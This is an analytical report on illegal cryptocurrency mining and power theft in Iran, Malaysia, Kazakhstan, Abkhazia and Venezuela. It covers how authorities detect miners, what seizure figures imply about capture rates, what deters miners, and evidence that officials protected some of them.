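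In many inspection campaigns aimed at customers whose contracts had ended, about half the visits found a loss. These cases are probably easier than most, because somebody without a contract shouldn't be using any power. Coma-Puig and Carmona warn that the records contain too many repeat offenders and too few customers from areas the company had neglected, so the software may learn the company's habits instead of the signs of theft.

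*Neighborhood Features Help Detecting Non-Technical Losses in Big Data Sets* (2016) used four years of monthly readings from 700,000 customers in Brazil, where about a third of 400,000 inspections found a loss. That rate may be higher than 3% only because theft was more common in Brazil.

Detecting mining is a different problem from detecting electricity theft, and there is much less evidence on it. For *Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining*, Amiri and Askari (2022) worked with the power distributor in Iran's Markazi province. They write that, according to Iranian distributors, many normal customers behave much like customers with illegal miners. Shakoor names water pumps and electric heaters as common false alarms.

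*Illegal Miner Detection based on Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Simorgh, Khandani and Amiri, 2025) used meter readings taken every 15 minutes from 58 customers in the same province, 41 of them miners. One group of algorithms sorted the customers into two clusters without labels showing which ones were miners. The best of these classified 62% of customers correctly using only the meter's own measurements. Adding features from dynamic mode decomposition, a technique that extracts recurring patterns from a series of readings, raised this to 74% but also produced more false alarms. Algorithms trained on labelled examples reached 85%.

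These scores are less impressive than they look. Calling every customer a miner would have scored 71%, so the 74% represents about two more correct answers out of 58. Miners are also much rarer among real customers than in this sample. If a province had 500,000 customers and 1,000 of them mined, a test that was right 85% of the time for both groups would catch 850 miners and wrongly flag almost 75,000 other customers. Inspectors who checked every flagged address would visit about 89 for each miner they found.

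www1.ru's *Russian Miners Face Hard Times* (2025) reports 98% accuracy for a method from South Ural State University. In the same imaginary province, 98% would still mean about ten false alarms for every miner. But the miners that the university describes sign up as households and then draw up to 200 kW, enough for 60 machines. A utility can find a household like that by sorting its customers by consumption.

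Mining sites can also be detected by how they distort the mains current. The current normally rises and falls in a smooth wave, but the power supplies in mining machines add faster waves called harmonics. Some harmonics add up in the neutral wire, which carries current back from the three phases of the supply. Dindar and Gül, in *The detection of illicit cryptocurrency mining farms with innovative approaches*, measured this pattern in field tests and argue that electricity distributors could use it to find illegal farms. Shakoor is sceptical, because other heavy equipment produces similar harmonics and the signals merge on a busy line. Utilities would also need extra instruments.

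### Tips, patrols and a TikTok video

Many searches rely on people instead of sensors. Iran, for example, offers rewards for tips, The National reported in June 2026. An informant can be a neighbour, an electrician or a former employee, and doesn't need to know whether the miner pays for power. This suits Iran, where miners who pay may still be breaking the law. But someone has to notice the machines before they can report them, and a miner with one quiet machine and no visitors may go unnoticed.

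Kazakhstan sent mobile groups of energy ministry staff and law enforcement officers. Between 18 and 20 February 2022, they shut down 34 illegal sites in four regions, with a combined load of 202 MW, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. The sites averaged about 6 MW, or 1,800 machines, each.

Sites that large need heavy equipment to connect to the grid, and local network companies usually know where that equipment is. KEGOC, the grid operator, had no right to inspect businesses. Inspectors who did have that right closed 34 sites in three days, so the main obstacle was probably a lack of legal authority, although officials may have known about some of the sites for a while.

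Officials in Abkhazia's capital, Sukhumi, went door to door and checked 1,112 flats, 712 houses and 405 basements, according to ForkLog's *In Abkhazia, miners face threat of equipment destruction*. Such a search can find even a single machine, whether or not its owner pays for the electricity, as long as inspectors get inside before somebody moves it. It was practical because Sukhumi is small. The local utility expected 13,000 meters to cover more than half its customers, so it had fewer than 26,000 customers. The same search in Malaysia would involve millions of buildings.

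One of Malaysia's most conspicuous mining operations was in ElementX Mall, a huge, largely empty complex overlooking the Strait of Malacca. Bitcoin miners moved in early in 2022 and had left by early 2025, but only after a video of the operation spread on TikTok, according to The Star. The Star does not accuse them of stealing electricity or call the site illegal, and TNB may have known about them all along as paying customers. Still, the case shows that a large operation can spend up to three years in a shopping mall without attracting much public attention.

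### Caught for stealing or for computing?

All 13,827 premises in Malaysia's count were included because they stole electricity. Miners who bought their power properly were within the law, so the authorities had no reason to count them. Court cases also concern electricity theft. In October 2022 a court in Ipoh fined a miner RM20,000 for bypassing a meter, according to the Energy Commission's *Individual Found Guilty of Electricity Theft for Bitcoin Mining Activities Fined RM20,000.00* (2022). Police seized 48 machines in Perak in November 2026 in a raid that also concerned an illegal connection, according to Astro Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar*.

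Running the machines produces heat and noise whether or not the operator pays for the power, so some of the 13,827 sites were probably first noticed because they were computing. Complaints can account for at most 15% of cases, and the number found by drones is unknown.

Internet traffic is the closest thing to direct evidence of mining. A machine in a mining pool exchanges messages with the pool's server all day, and an internet provider can recognise the server's address or the messages' format. Shakoor describes a Czech study that began with 3.6 billion traffic records and had to cut them to 16 million before analysis. Shakoor also says miners commonly hide the messages in a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection through another server. Malaysia's communications regulator takes part in raids, but the detection methods Fadillah described to parliament do not include traffic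 monitoring. Yunus and Yusof report the same methods in *Billions lost to Bitcoin farms*.

A miner who paid for electricity would be easiest to find through billing records, which the utility already has and can search without visiting the site. Twenty-five machines use about 60,000 kWh a month, far more than any normal house. One machine would be harder to identify, because it uses about 2,400 kWh a month, and a pump or a few heaters could use as much.

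Mining is much harder to detect in factories. Shakoor describes owners who shut down their less profitable production lines and use the power for mining, or who mine on holidays. The factory's total electricity consumption barely changes, so comparing it with the previous year's reveals little. An inspector would have to ask why the factory was making fewer goods with the same amount of electricity, or go inside.

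A utility also has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time, unless it loses money on that customer or the government orders it to. TNB looks for electricity thieves because it loses money on them, but a miner who pays the full price is a large and steady customer. Iran's distributors have more reason to look for paying miners, because household electricity is subsidized.

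## How much did seizures catch, and did mining fall?

By February 2025 Tavanir, Iran's state power company, had confiscated over 240,000 illegal mining machines, and estimates suggested that three times as many were still running, according to IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025). Taken at face value, this means the authorities had found a quarter of the machines:

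240,000 ÷ (240,000 + 720,000) = 25%

Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* reports that a deputy head of Tavanir estimated about 700,000 rigs were still running, which would put the capture rate at about 26%. In July 2025, Iran International reported that the company attributed the load that disappeared during that summer's internet outage to more than 900,000 machines. Seizures had passed 250,000 by then, so the capture rate would be similar, at about 22%.

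The research centre of Iran's parliament estimated in 2026 that mining drew 930–1,200 MW, according to Kiyan Online's *۱۴ درصد ناترازی تابستان زیر سر ماینرها بود* (2026), a summary of the centre's study. The centre assumed small, old machines that draw 1.3–1.5 kW each, which works out at roughly 700,000 machines and a capture rate of about 26%. If the machines draw 3.3 kW each, like those in the Abkhaz barn, the same load would mean 280,000–360,000 machines and a capture rate of 41–47%.

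### Years of seizures, one moment of mining

All these percentages are misleading because they compare seizures over several years with the machines running at one moment. Suppose a town always has 100 illegal machines, because owners replace every one they lose, and police seize ten a year. After five years, police have seized 50 and 100 are still running, so this method gives a capture rate of 33% (50 out of 150). After ten years it gives 50%, even though police still miss nine out of ten machines in any given year.

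In October 2026, Alireza Salimi, a member of the Iranian parliament's presiding board, said the authorities had identified over 300,000 illegal machines since March 2020 (Asgari, 2026, *استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز سالانه 2.5میلیارد دلار به کشور خسارت می‌زند*). That is about 46,000 a year. If 300,000 to 700,000 machines were running at any one time, the authorities found 7–15% of them each year.

Seizures may have slowed in 2026. *İran polisi* (Odoğlu, 2026) reports that Iranian police seized 7,556 machines in four months, which is a rate of about 23,000 a year. Tavanir's inspectors may have found others.

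The running totals are also hard to reconcile. Tavanir's chief executive said the 240,000 seizures took place over the past three years. But in about October 2021, ForkLog's *Media*, citing the Financial Tribune, had already reported 221,390 seizures. If both were right, the total would have passed 460,000 by early 2025, and Salimi's figure of 300,000 would be far too low. More likely, the 240,000 is a running total from about 2020, and the authorities seized only about 19,000 more machines in over three years. That would still be oddly few, because inspectors in Tehran alone found 9,404 machines in part of 2022, according to Iran International's *Iranian Police Seize Over 9,000 Cryptocurrency Mining Devices*.

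Tavanir said the 240,000 machines had consumed 800 MW, or 3.3 kW each. It probably calculated this total from the number of machines, since they never all ran at once and so couldn't be measured together. In January 2021, the company's head at the time said 45,000 seized machines had drawn 95 MW, according to CoinDesk's *Iran Reportedly Seizes 45K Bitcoin Mining Machines After Closure of Illegal Operations* (2021). That is only 2.1 kW each. Under the research centre's assumption, the 240,000 machines would have drawn 310–360 MW, less than half of Tavanir's figure.

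Officials can be careless with such numbers. In February 2025 the head of Tavanir said that mining one bitcoin took as much electricity as 440 homes in Tehran. Prime reported that by December 2026 a member of the parliamentary legal commission was saying that mining equipment used as much as 440 homes in an hour.

### Big sites and small ones

The number of sites is more informative than the number of machines, because it suggests that the sites found later were much smaller. By the time of the 2021 report, Tavanir had shut down 5,756 farms, with an average of 38 machines each. By October 2026 the authorities had found 17,000 sites. If the two counts use the same definitions, the roughly 11,200 sites found in between had only about seven machines each. In Alborz province, officials similarly took 168 machines from the 26 farms they closed between March and June 2025, or six or seven per farm.

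Inspectors now have to find five sites to seize as many machines as they used to seize at one. They may have found the large farms first, or miners may have split up their machines to avoid attention.

Kazakhstan probably had the highest capture rate. Over three days in February 2022, inspectors shut down 202 MW of illegal mining, between half and two-thirds of the 300–400 MW that KEGOC had attributed to grey miners in November 2021. Kazakhstan's prime minister counted 34 illegal sites, while Forkast, citing the energy ministry, reported 13 with the same total load. Perhaps the 13 farms had 34 separate buildings or connections, or the ministry updated one number and not the other.

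The capture rate in Kazakhstan is approximate. KEGOC's estimate was three months old, some miners may have left in the meantime, and the 202 MW could be the capacity of the connections rather than the power the machines drew. The government also said that illegal mining took place in every region, although the 34 sites were in only four.

Asked in parliament why prosecutions were so rare, Malaysia's deputy home minister, Shamsul Anuar, said that 3,049 raids from 2022 to May 2026 had led to 629 arrests, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real*. That is about one arrest for every five raids. Police had arrested 627 people in roughly two years from 2020, according to DigitalMoneyBox's *Malaysia Detains Over 600 People for Stealing Electricity to Mine Cryptocurrency*. If the two counts don't overlap, arrests fell from about 300 a year to about 140.

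TNB, the utility, was finding about 2,300 premises a year where miners stole power, while police carried out only about 690 raids a year. Some raids covered several premises, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but TNB probably handled many cases by cutting the connection without involving the police. Nobody can calculate a capture rate for Malaysia without an estimate of how many machines are still running.

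| Campaign | Sites | Machines or load | Average site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, up to about October 2021 | 5,756 | 221,390 machines | 38 machines (about 130 kW) |
| Iran, from then to October 2026 | about 11,200 | about 79,000 machines | 7 machines (about 23 kW) |
| Malaysia, 2022 to May 2026 | 3,049 raids | 75,578 machines | 25 machines (about 80 kW) |
| Kazakhstan, February 2022 | 34 or 13 | 202 MW | 6 MW or 16 MW |
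| Maracay, Venezuela, May 2024 | 1 | 2,304 machines | about 7 MW |

The loads for Iran and Malaysia are based on an assumed 3.3 kW per machine. Closing one site in Kazakhstan removed as much load as closing over 250 of the smaller sites in Iran would.

### Venezuela's repeated crackdowns

Venezuela had seized over 11,000 machines by May 2024, according to Rafael Lacava, governor of Carabobo state, cited by CriptoNoticias. About a fifth of them came from one farm in the El Viñedo industrial zone of Maracay, which police and the national guard raided on 16 May. CriptoNoticias identifies the machines as S19J Pros, a model of ASIC. It also links the raid to the corruption case around the state oil company, so investigators may have found the farm by tracing money rather than electricity use.

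Regulators had halted mining 14 months before that raid, so the farm in Maracay had either kept running despite the halt or opened after it. After the raid, the energy ministry announced a plan to cut miners off the grid, but mining continued. In September 2024 soldiers found 35 machines at a farm in the state of Guárico. The government reportedly banned mining in May 2026, which it would hardly have needed to do if the earlier measures had worked.

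CriptoNoticias adds that some owners might get their equipment back. A machine that police return still counts in the seizure total, even if the owner resumes mining with it.

### Did Iran's miners use less power?

In May 2021, 85% of Iran's mining was unlicensed, and the country's 50 licensed centres drew 209 MW, according to Fortune (2021). If the 85% is a share of electricity use, all miners together drew about 1,400 MW. The government then ordered the licensed centres to stop until the end of September, which could have saved at most 209 MW. Illegal mining continued, and a Tavanir official partly blamed it for blackouts that August, according to Iran International's *Deputy Tavanir*.

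The research centre's range of 930–1,200 MW, which includes licensed mining, is 14–33% below the 2021 figure. Mining may have fallen after 250,000 seizures, but the methods differ so much that the gap could easily come from an error in either estimate. Tavanir's figures show no sign of a fall. Its current head, Mohammad Allahdad, said in October 2026 that miners were drawing over 2,000 MW, some of it from gas generators, and that more than 95% of them used unauthorised power.

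The centre reached the lower end of its range by comparing electricity use before and after the authorities cut off the internet in January 2026. A week after the cut, average demand between 3 and 5 a.m. was 930 MW lower. This is a better estimate than Tavanir's 2,400 MW from the 2025 outage, because most shops and offices are closed at that hour anyway. A change in the weather could still have affected the result, and any miners with satellite internet would have kept running. In the operations in which they seized 7,556 mining machines, Iranian police also found 997 smuggled terminals for Starlink, a satellite internet service.

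The centre based the upper end on Iran's hashrate, which it estimated at 10 EH/s at the end of 2025. Its assumptions imply that the typical Iranian mining machine uses about 100 joules per trillion guesses, like a model from around 2016. Newer machines would need much less power for the same hashrate, so the upper end is more likely to be too high than too low.

Other analysts estimated that global hashrate fell by 5% to 12% during the 2025 outage, according to remarks by Allahdad that Marin Consult translated. He considered 12% very large. Analysts can't measure global hashrate directly, so they infer it from how quickly new blocks arrive, which is partly luck. On a day when the network should produce 144 blocks, the typical random variation is the square root of 144, or 12 blocks, which is about 8%. A fall of 5–12% on a single day could therefore be chance, and would be weak evidence about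 Iran.

The centre's figures also show that Iran's hashrate fell sharply in 2026, to about 2 EH/s, after the war that began in late February. On the centre's assumptions, over 500,000 machines must have stopped. But the total number of machines seized rose by only about 50,000 between July 2025 and October 2026, so seizures can explain less than a tenth of the drop.

The war is a much better explanation. ThaiCERT's *Internet in Iran Nearly Goes Dark Amid U.S. and Israeli Military Operations* (2026) reports that internet connectivity fell to about 4% of its normal level on the first day. Allahdad said attacks had hit about 4,500 MW of the power industry's supply. If the hashrate estimates are right, the war stopped more machines in a few weeks than inspectors had found in six years.

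This makes Allahdad's figure of over 2,000 MW even harder to accept than Tavanir's similar one from 2025. At 2 EH/s, miners drawing that much power would use 1,000 joules per trillion guesses, ten times what the centre assumed for old equipment. Either most miners had returned by October, or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

Changes in Iran's power shortage don't show whether mining fell. Allahdad said the deficit shrank by about 10,000 MW in the summer of 2026. That is roughly five times his estimate of mining's power use, so even if every miner had stopped, most of the improvement must have come from something else.

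Removing illegal mining would still help. The research centre estimates that it would raise the share of summer hours with no shortage from 5.2% to 33.6%, because many shortages are small. It would do much less about the largest shortages, reducing the share of hours with a deficit above 10,000 MW from 17.9% to 12.3%.

Electricity readings from one neighbourhood before and after a raid would be better evidence than any of these national figures. In Kuwait, hidden farms distorted the load of whole neighbourhoods before the authorities began seizing machines, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs*. In Ahvaz, Iran, the head of the local power distributor said 108 machines in an abandoned factory had lowered the voltage across the area and prompted complaints. If the voltage recovered after such a raid, the local load had probably fallen, although the owner could have resumed mining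 in another district.

### What does a miner risk?

Seizures could also reduce mining by frightening people off. Whether they do depends on a sum that any miner can work out:

expected profit = (monthly income × expected months of running) − price of the machine − (chance of being caught × fine)

If a bitcoin is worth $60,000 and the whole network runs at 1,000 EH/s, the profit equation for mining gives earnings of about $81 a month for a machine that makes 100 trillion guesses a second. Allahdad said Iranian farmers pay less than 0.2 US cents per kWh. If the machine draws 3 kW, running it on a farm's connection costs about $4 a month, which leaves $77.

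The machine's price can come from Malaysia. Police in the state of Terengganu valued 45 seized machines at RM225,000, The Vibes reported, which is about $1,200 each. For the chance of being caught, 1% a month is roughly in the middle of the Iranian estimates. Iranian law allows a fine of up to three times the value of the machine, on top of confiscation. Over three years, and ignoring changes in the coin price and the network's hashrate, the results are:

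| Chance of seizure each month | Fine the miner actually pays | Expected profit over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | about $1,140 |
| 3% | None | about $510 |
| 1% | $3,600 | about $45 |

Collecting the full fine would remove nearly all of the miner's profit even if inspectors found no more machines, while tripling the chance of seizure would still leave a reasonable profit. But Allahdad said that when inspectors find an illegal farm, the owner often pays only limited damages, and Salimi complained that gaps in the law prevented effective action.

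The example may understate the incentive to mine illegally. Salimi put a miner's margin at about 45 million tomans per machine a month. That would be over $500 at the July 2025 exchange rate, so either the toman has lost much of its value since then or Salimi was assuming a much better machine. With a margin of $500 a month, a miner would still make a large profit after paying the full fine.

The bill now before Iran's parliament would charge miners two to four times the value of the power they used. The effect depends heavily on how courts value that power. The machine in the example uses about 2,200 kWh a month. At the price farmers pay, four times the value comes to less than $18 for each month of mining, which is too little to deter a miner. At the export price, which Allahdad put at about ten cents per kWh, it comes to over $860, which would probably make a miner stop.

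Malaysian miners face a similar choice. The 45 machines in Terengganu were worth RM225,000 and were using about RM36,000 of stolen electricity a month. Police made no arrests during the raids. In 2022, a court in Ipoh fined a miner RM20,000. A fine of that size would equal about 17 days of the electricity theft in Terengganu, and would be a far smaller loss than the machines.

Getting a licence isn't attractive in Iran, because licensed miners pay the export price for electricity. At that price, the machine in the example would use about $216 of electricity a month to earn $81. This is probably a bigger reason than weak policing that so few Iranian miners have a licence.

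Changing the price of electricity can affect machines that inspectors never find. The research centre concluded that, at Iran's 2026 prices, mining is no longer profitable on a household connection but still can be at agricultural, commercial, industrial and public-sector rates. Raising those rates would put pressure on every miner who receives a bill, but not on miners with illegal connections or those who take electricity from a power station's internal supply, which the centre lists among the main sources of power for illegal mining.

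## Who protected the miners, and how?

A power station uses some of its own electricity to run pumps, fans and lights, and a miner can hardly connect machines to that supply without help from somebody who works there. This is a form of official protection, in which officials or powerful owners help a site get power, warn it or spare it punishment. Political tolerance is a government's choice not to enforce a rule it could enforce. Either can exist without the other. A minister may want every mining farm closed but fail because a local engineer is selling power connections. A miner whom the government has decided to ignore doesn't need to bribe anyone.

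The evidence of protection is mostly poor, because the people involved hide their role and many of their accusers are political opponents. No court appears to have convicted anyone of protecting miners in the cases below.

| Place | Protection | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Rich businessmen and former officials had links to mining companies | A state agency named them; no known convictions |
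| Kazakhstan | Power companies secretly sold household electricity to miners | Under investigation, with one suspect |
| Abkhazia | A member of the president's circle owned a large farm | Social media claim; the interior ministry named other owners |
| Iran | The Revolutionary Guards mined and kept inspectors away | Alleged, mostly without a traceable source |
| Iran | A large farm with Chinese investors had an official permit | Well documented, but legal |
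| Venezuela | Political police ran machines they had seized | Alleged by victims and a former intelligence chief |
| Venezuela | Heads of the mining regulator joined a corruption network | On trial, mainly over oil sales |

### Owners with connections

On 15 March 2022 Kazakhstan's Financial Monitoring Agency, which investigates financial crime, announced that 106 mining businesses had stopped work. According to Gkritsi (2022), in *Kazakhstan Crackdown Forces 106 More Crypto Mines to Close*, 55 closed voluntarily and the authorities shut the other 51. The agency had also opened 25 criminal cases and seized 67,000 machines, worth about $193 million. At the 2.5–3 kW per machine that the energy ministry assumed, those machines would draw 170–200 MW. That is close to the 202 MW that inspectors had shut down in February, so the two totals may overlap, although Gkritsi counts the 106 closures as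 new.

Unusually, the agency also named owners. According to the list quoted in ForkLog's *Over 100 Bitcoin-mining firms shut down in Kazakhstan*, the companies that closed voluntarily included some linked to Bolat Nazarbayev, brother of former president Nursultan Nazarbayev, and to Kairat Sharipbayev, former chairman of the state gas company QazaqGaz. Tlegen Matkenov, a former department head in the interior ministry, was also on the list. He is presumably the unnamed former head of the national police's drug crime department in OCCRP's *Kazakhstan Arrests 23 for Running Crypto Crime Ring* (2022). Gkritsi adds Kairat Itegmenov, whom Forbes ranked as the country's 17th richest man.

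The list is good evidence that well-connected people had interests in mining, but weaker evidence that anyone protected them. The agency published Bolat Nazarbayev's name under a headline about illegal mining, but IntelliNews noted that the agency did not directly accuse him of it. Companies in the voluntary group took their equipment with them, which could mean that the authorities were lenient with powerful people or that these companies had broken no serious rule.

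Alexander Klebanov, also in the voluntary group, chaired Central Asian Electric Power Corporation, which supplies more than two million people. Someone in that position would know where the grid had spare capacity and have little reason to fear a report from the supplier. But the agency's published list does not show that his company powered any of the farms.

In Abkhazia, officials denied that large farms existed. Then one was found in the former mining village of Akarmara, apparently in the winter of 2023–24. JAMnews reported that people on social media claimed it had 500 machines and belonged to an "influential person" close to Aslan Bzhania, then president. A week later, the interior ministry said the owners were two ordinary residents. It seems to have counted 108 machines (JAMnews is unclear about which count was the ministry's, but a local Telegram channel also used 108). At 3.3 kW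 each, 108 machines would draw about 360 kW and 500 would draw 1,650 kW.

The ministry's delay made people suspicious, but it doesn't prove that officials altered the count. The Telegram channel, citing unofficial sources, said the head of the district administration had resigned over the discovery. If so, someone probably thought local officials had known about the farm or should have, but the resignation still wouldn't identify the farm's owner.

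### Iran's Revolutionary Guards

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps is a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business interests. The most serious allegation about its mining is in *How Iran's Cryptocurrency Gamble Empowers the Revolutionary Guards and Drains the State*, an article published by the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy think tank. According to the article, the energy ministry tried to close an illegal farm in 2021, the Guards resisted with weapons, and the intelligence ministry did not answer a request for help. The article gives no location, exact date or source for the clash, so readers cannot check the claim.

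The article also describes a 2022 law that let military institutions set up their own electricity connections. According to the article, this gave the Guards subsidised or free power that they could use for mining with little oversight. This claim is more useful because the text of the law is public. But it shows only that there was an opportunity to mine unseen, not that anyone used it.

Financial evidence is indirect too. The United States and Israel have targeted Bitcoin wallets that they link to the Guards, and The Times of Israel's *Amid rolling blackouts in Iran, some blame power-intensive cryptocurrency mining* infers that the Guards "may be involved" in mining, but someone can own bitcoins without having mined them. *Iran’s Crypto Economy in 2025*, by the payment-tracing firm TRM Labs, offers more direct evidence. It reports that dormant wallets linked to mining sent money to the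 Iranian exchange Nobitex after hackers robbed it. TRM Labs infers from this that the Iranian state relies on mining, though private miners also use exchanges.

BeInCrypto's *Bitcoin Gets the Headlines, But Iran’s IRGC Runs on Something Else* reports an estimate that the Guards accounted for nearly half of Iran's cryptocurrency activity in late 2025. The estimate is very weak evidence about mining, because most of the activity seems to have involved stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, which are not mined with ASICs.

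Claims about religious institutions also rest on opportunity. CoinDesk reported that mosques and religious schools receive free electricity, and that Iran's deputy energy minister said some farms were based in them. In 2019 Iranians shared photographs of at least one farm in a mosque, and the government asked clerics to issue religious rulings against stealing electricity. The journalist Ehsan Norouzi wrote that the Guards control a broad network of such places, but told CoinDesk there was no proof that all of them mined.

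Iran's religious foundations, which own large businesses, may also have sheltered miners. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, describes one of them, the Fifteen Khordad Foundation, as entirely outside government oversight. Inspectors might well struggle to enter a factory owned by such a foundation. This makes the foundations worth investigating, but it does not show that any of them housed a mining farm.

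The evidence as a whole makes it likely that parts of the Iranian state profit from mining, but it does not connect the Guards to any particular illegal farm or show what share of Iran's unlicensed machines they own.

### Help from inside the power companies

The best-documented case of insider help is in East Kazakhstan. In 2025 the Financial Monitoring Agency and the National Security Committee, the country's main intelligence service, announced that power companies there had secretly diverted electricity meant for households and public buildings to miners for two years. Narikbaeva's *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms* reports an illegal profit of 9 billion tenge. Investigators identified one person, who had allegedly spent the money on two flats in Astana and four cars, and a court seized the flats and cars. The investigation was still open when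 Narikbaeva wrote.

The agency said the companies had supplied over 50 megawatt-hours, roughly what a city of 50,000–70,000 people uses in a year. The figure can't be right, because it comes to less than one kilowatt-hour per resident. Two mining machines would use more than that city's supposed total in a year. The figure would also imply an impossibly high profit of 180,000 tenge (about $350) per kWh.

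The figures make sense if the agency meant a load of 50 MW:

50 MW × 17,520 hours in two years = 876 million kWh

9 billion tenge ÷ 876 million kWh ≈ 10 tenge, or about 2 US cents, per kWh

This profit is believable for electricity bought at a household price and resold to miners. A constant 50 MW would also supply about 7,300 kWh a year to each person in a city of 60,000, which is reasonable if the city has some industry. Narikbaeva also quotes the legal limit on sales to miners in megawatt-hours, but it is presumably 1 MW, which would mean the companies supplied about 50 times the limit.

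Fifty megawatts would power about 15,000 mining machines. Kazakhstan's inspectors had shut down larger loads in a few days in 2022, so finding the equipment was probably not the main problem. An outsider checking the companies' accounts would have seen the electricity recorded as going to homes and public buildings, as it was supposed to. The people best placed to notice the discrepancy worked for the companies profiting from it.

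Some protection comes from criminal gangs rather than officials. In August 2022 Kazakh police arrested 23 people suspected of using threats and blackmail to make IT specialists run illegal mining farms in Talgar, near Almaty, OCCRP reported. Police described some of the suspects as specialists in extortion and the "patronage" of illegal miners. The gang allegedly made $300,000–500,000 a month. One suspect was a serviceman with an assault rifle, but that alone doesn't show the army was involved.

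Police valued the Talgar equipment at about $7 million. The Financial Monitoring Agency's figures imply a price of roughly $2,900 per machine, so that sum would buy about 2,400 machines, which would draw 7 or 8 MW. The local network company would ordinarily know about a connection of that size. Its staff may have helped the gang, feared it, or believed a false account of what the power was for.

### Licences, special zones and cheap power

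Official status can protect a site without a bribe, because inspectors expect to find large electrical equipment there. Sadikhova reports in *Kazakhstan unveils illegally operating mining farm (UPDATE)* that Kazakh investigators found an illegal farm in February 2022 inside the Saryarka special economic zone, which has its own business rules. The authorities forcibly closed 51 businesses, some of which they suspected of placing machines in such zones without permission.

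Other mining companies joined Astana Hub, a state technology park whose members pay less tax. In April 2022, members of parliament asked the government to recover the tax benefits and punish the officials responsible. Sklyar (2022), then deputy prime minister, replied that the digital ministry was checking whether the companies had been entitled to join, and that it had begun changing the park's rules to exclude data centres that host miners. His reply confirms that the park had admitted miners, but officials may have let them in through carelessness or because the old rules allowed it.

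Akbar Hasan Beklou, head of the electricity distributor for Iran's Tehran province, said that mining farms often pose as industrial businesses to get cheap power, according to CoinGeek. This works because both the tariff and the expected load depend on what the customer claims to make. Orda.kz's *Three Astana Residents Fined for Illegal Cryptocurrency Mining Operation* reports that three people similarly ran a farm for two years as an "engine processing center". Investigators seized 1,257 pieces of mining equipment, which would draw about 4 MW if all of them were ASICs.

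An Iranian-Chinese investment group ran a mining farm in Rafsanjan, in south-eastern Iran, with an official permit. CoinDesk's sources identified the Chinese investor as a mining company called RHY. According to Yeni Şafak, state media put the farm's consumption at 175 MW of the 600 MW allotted to all licensed miners. CoinDesk cites a monthly bill showing a little under 60 MW. The farm may have had equipment for 175 MW and used only about a third of that capacity, or state media may have exaggerated when the authorities needed an explanation for power cuts.

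*Power outages rekindle controversies over Bitcoin mining in Iran* (Sinaiee, 2024) reports that activists and journalists alleged that "a military entity", presumably the Guards, was a partner in the Rafsanjan farm. Chinese involvement is better established than military involvement. The farm's early access to cheap power also has an innocent explanation. Omid Alavi, head of the Iranian company Vira Miners, told CoinDesk that the investors had come before Iran regulated mining and had paid the ordinary industrial rate. The investment group's chairman said they were paying 4,000 rials per kWh by 2021, about twice the rate CoinDesk gives for miners. He wanted the farm to reopen, so he had a reason to stress how much it paid.

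Another Chinese businessman, Liu Ping, co-founder of the mining pool Lubian, told a Chinese outlet that his company had its own customs channels in Iran and good relations with two ministries and "even the army". He may have been boasting to attract customers. Dmytro Ziablov, whose Ukrainian company ran a 2 MW site in Iran, said getting a licence took two and a half months and was feasible "with some persistence, connections and resources". If connections helped companies get a licence, the licensing system favoured insiders even when the mining was legal.

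### Venezuela's police as miners

Venezuela's security services seem to have found miners efficiently and then taken over their machines. Leopoldo López, an opposition politician under house arrest from 2017, talked with the political police who guarded him. In *Crypto in Venezuela* (López and Doucette, 2024), he recalls an officer explaining the method. The police asked the electricity company for consumption patterns, treated high, irregular use as a sign of a possible mine, and went to the site to seize the machines. The officer said they then ran the farms instead of closing them.

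López has a strong motive to portray the government as criminal, and his story depends on a private conversation. He also cites an exiled miner who said the police had seized more than 6,000 of his machines and operated them. Other sources offer some support. A former intelligence director said the government ran secret farms. Mauricio di Bartolomeo, a co-founder of the finance company Ledn, said the government took his family's machines in 2018 and returned them five years later, worn from heavy use (Angelo, 2026, *‘There’s so much corruption, embezzlement and missing money’*). Di Bartolomeo rejects rumours that Venezuela has a huge hidden Bitcoin reserve, so he doesn't accept every accusation against the government.

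The army did some of its mining openly. In November 2020 its engineers opened a mining centre in Caracas with the regulator, SUNACRIP, which was therefore helping a competitor of the private miners it supervised. A video described the expected income as "unblockable", meaning that sanctions couldn't stop it. López and Doucette think SUNACRIP's rules on licences and mining pools, issued in September 2020, pushed out small miners in favour of the state, the military and their business allies.

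In March 2023 the authorities arrested SUNACRIP's head, Joselit Ramírez. They also detained two officials from its digital mining office, Rajiv Mosqueda and Renny Barrientos, according to Diario El Vistazo. The trial of Ramírez and 63 other defendants opened in April 2026.

The main accusation in this case concerns oil, not the protection of miners. CriptoNoticias reported that, according to the chief prosecutor, the state oil company had assigned cargoes of crude to SUNACRIP without controls and never received the proceeds. The arrest of two mining officials suggests that their office was part of the network, but not that they sold licences or tipped off miners about raids. If the charges are true, the body policing mining had corrupt leaders, but the case is weak evidence of what they did for any particular mining farm.

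### Did the authorities only catch small miners?

Iranian media reported raids on mining operations almost daily in 2024, according to The Times of Israel. In a video that Iranians shared that year, someone off camera asks how the electricity company could have missed a huge farm that the authorities had uncovered. Iran's energy minister, Abbas Aliabadi, said that inspectors had found large organised farms as well as household ones, but he gave no figures. Seizures have shifted towards smaller sites since 2021. This could be because the remaining large farms are protected, or because miners divide their machines among several flats, which Iran's licensed miners say is common.

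Abkhaz law gave miners a clear reason to divide ownership of a farm, at least on paper. JAMnews reported that, as of early 2025, criminal liability began at 300 kilowatt-hours, presumably meaning a load of 300 kW, or about 90 machines. Robert Kiut, the interior minister, complained that whenever police found a farm that large, several people claimed to own parts of it, so each faced only an administrative penalty. The Akarmara farm's 108 machines, at 3.3 kW each, would have put a single owner over the limit, but two equal owners would have had about 180 kW each. That fits the pattern Kiut described, though two people may really have owned the farm.

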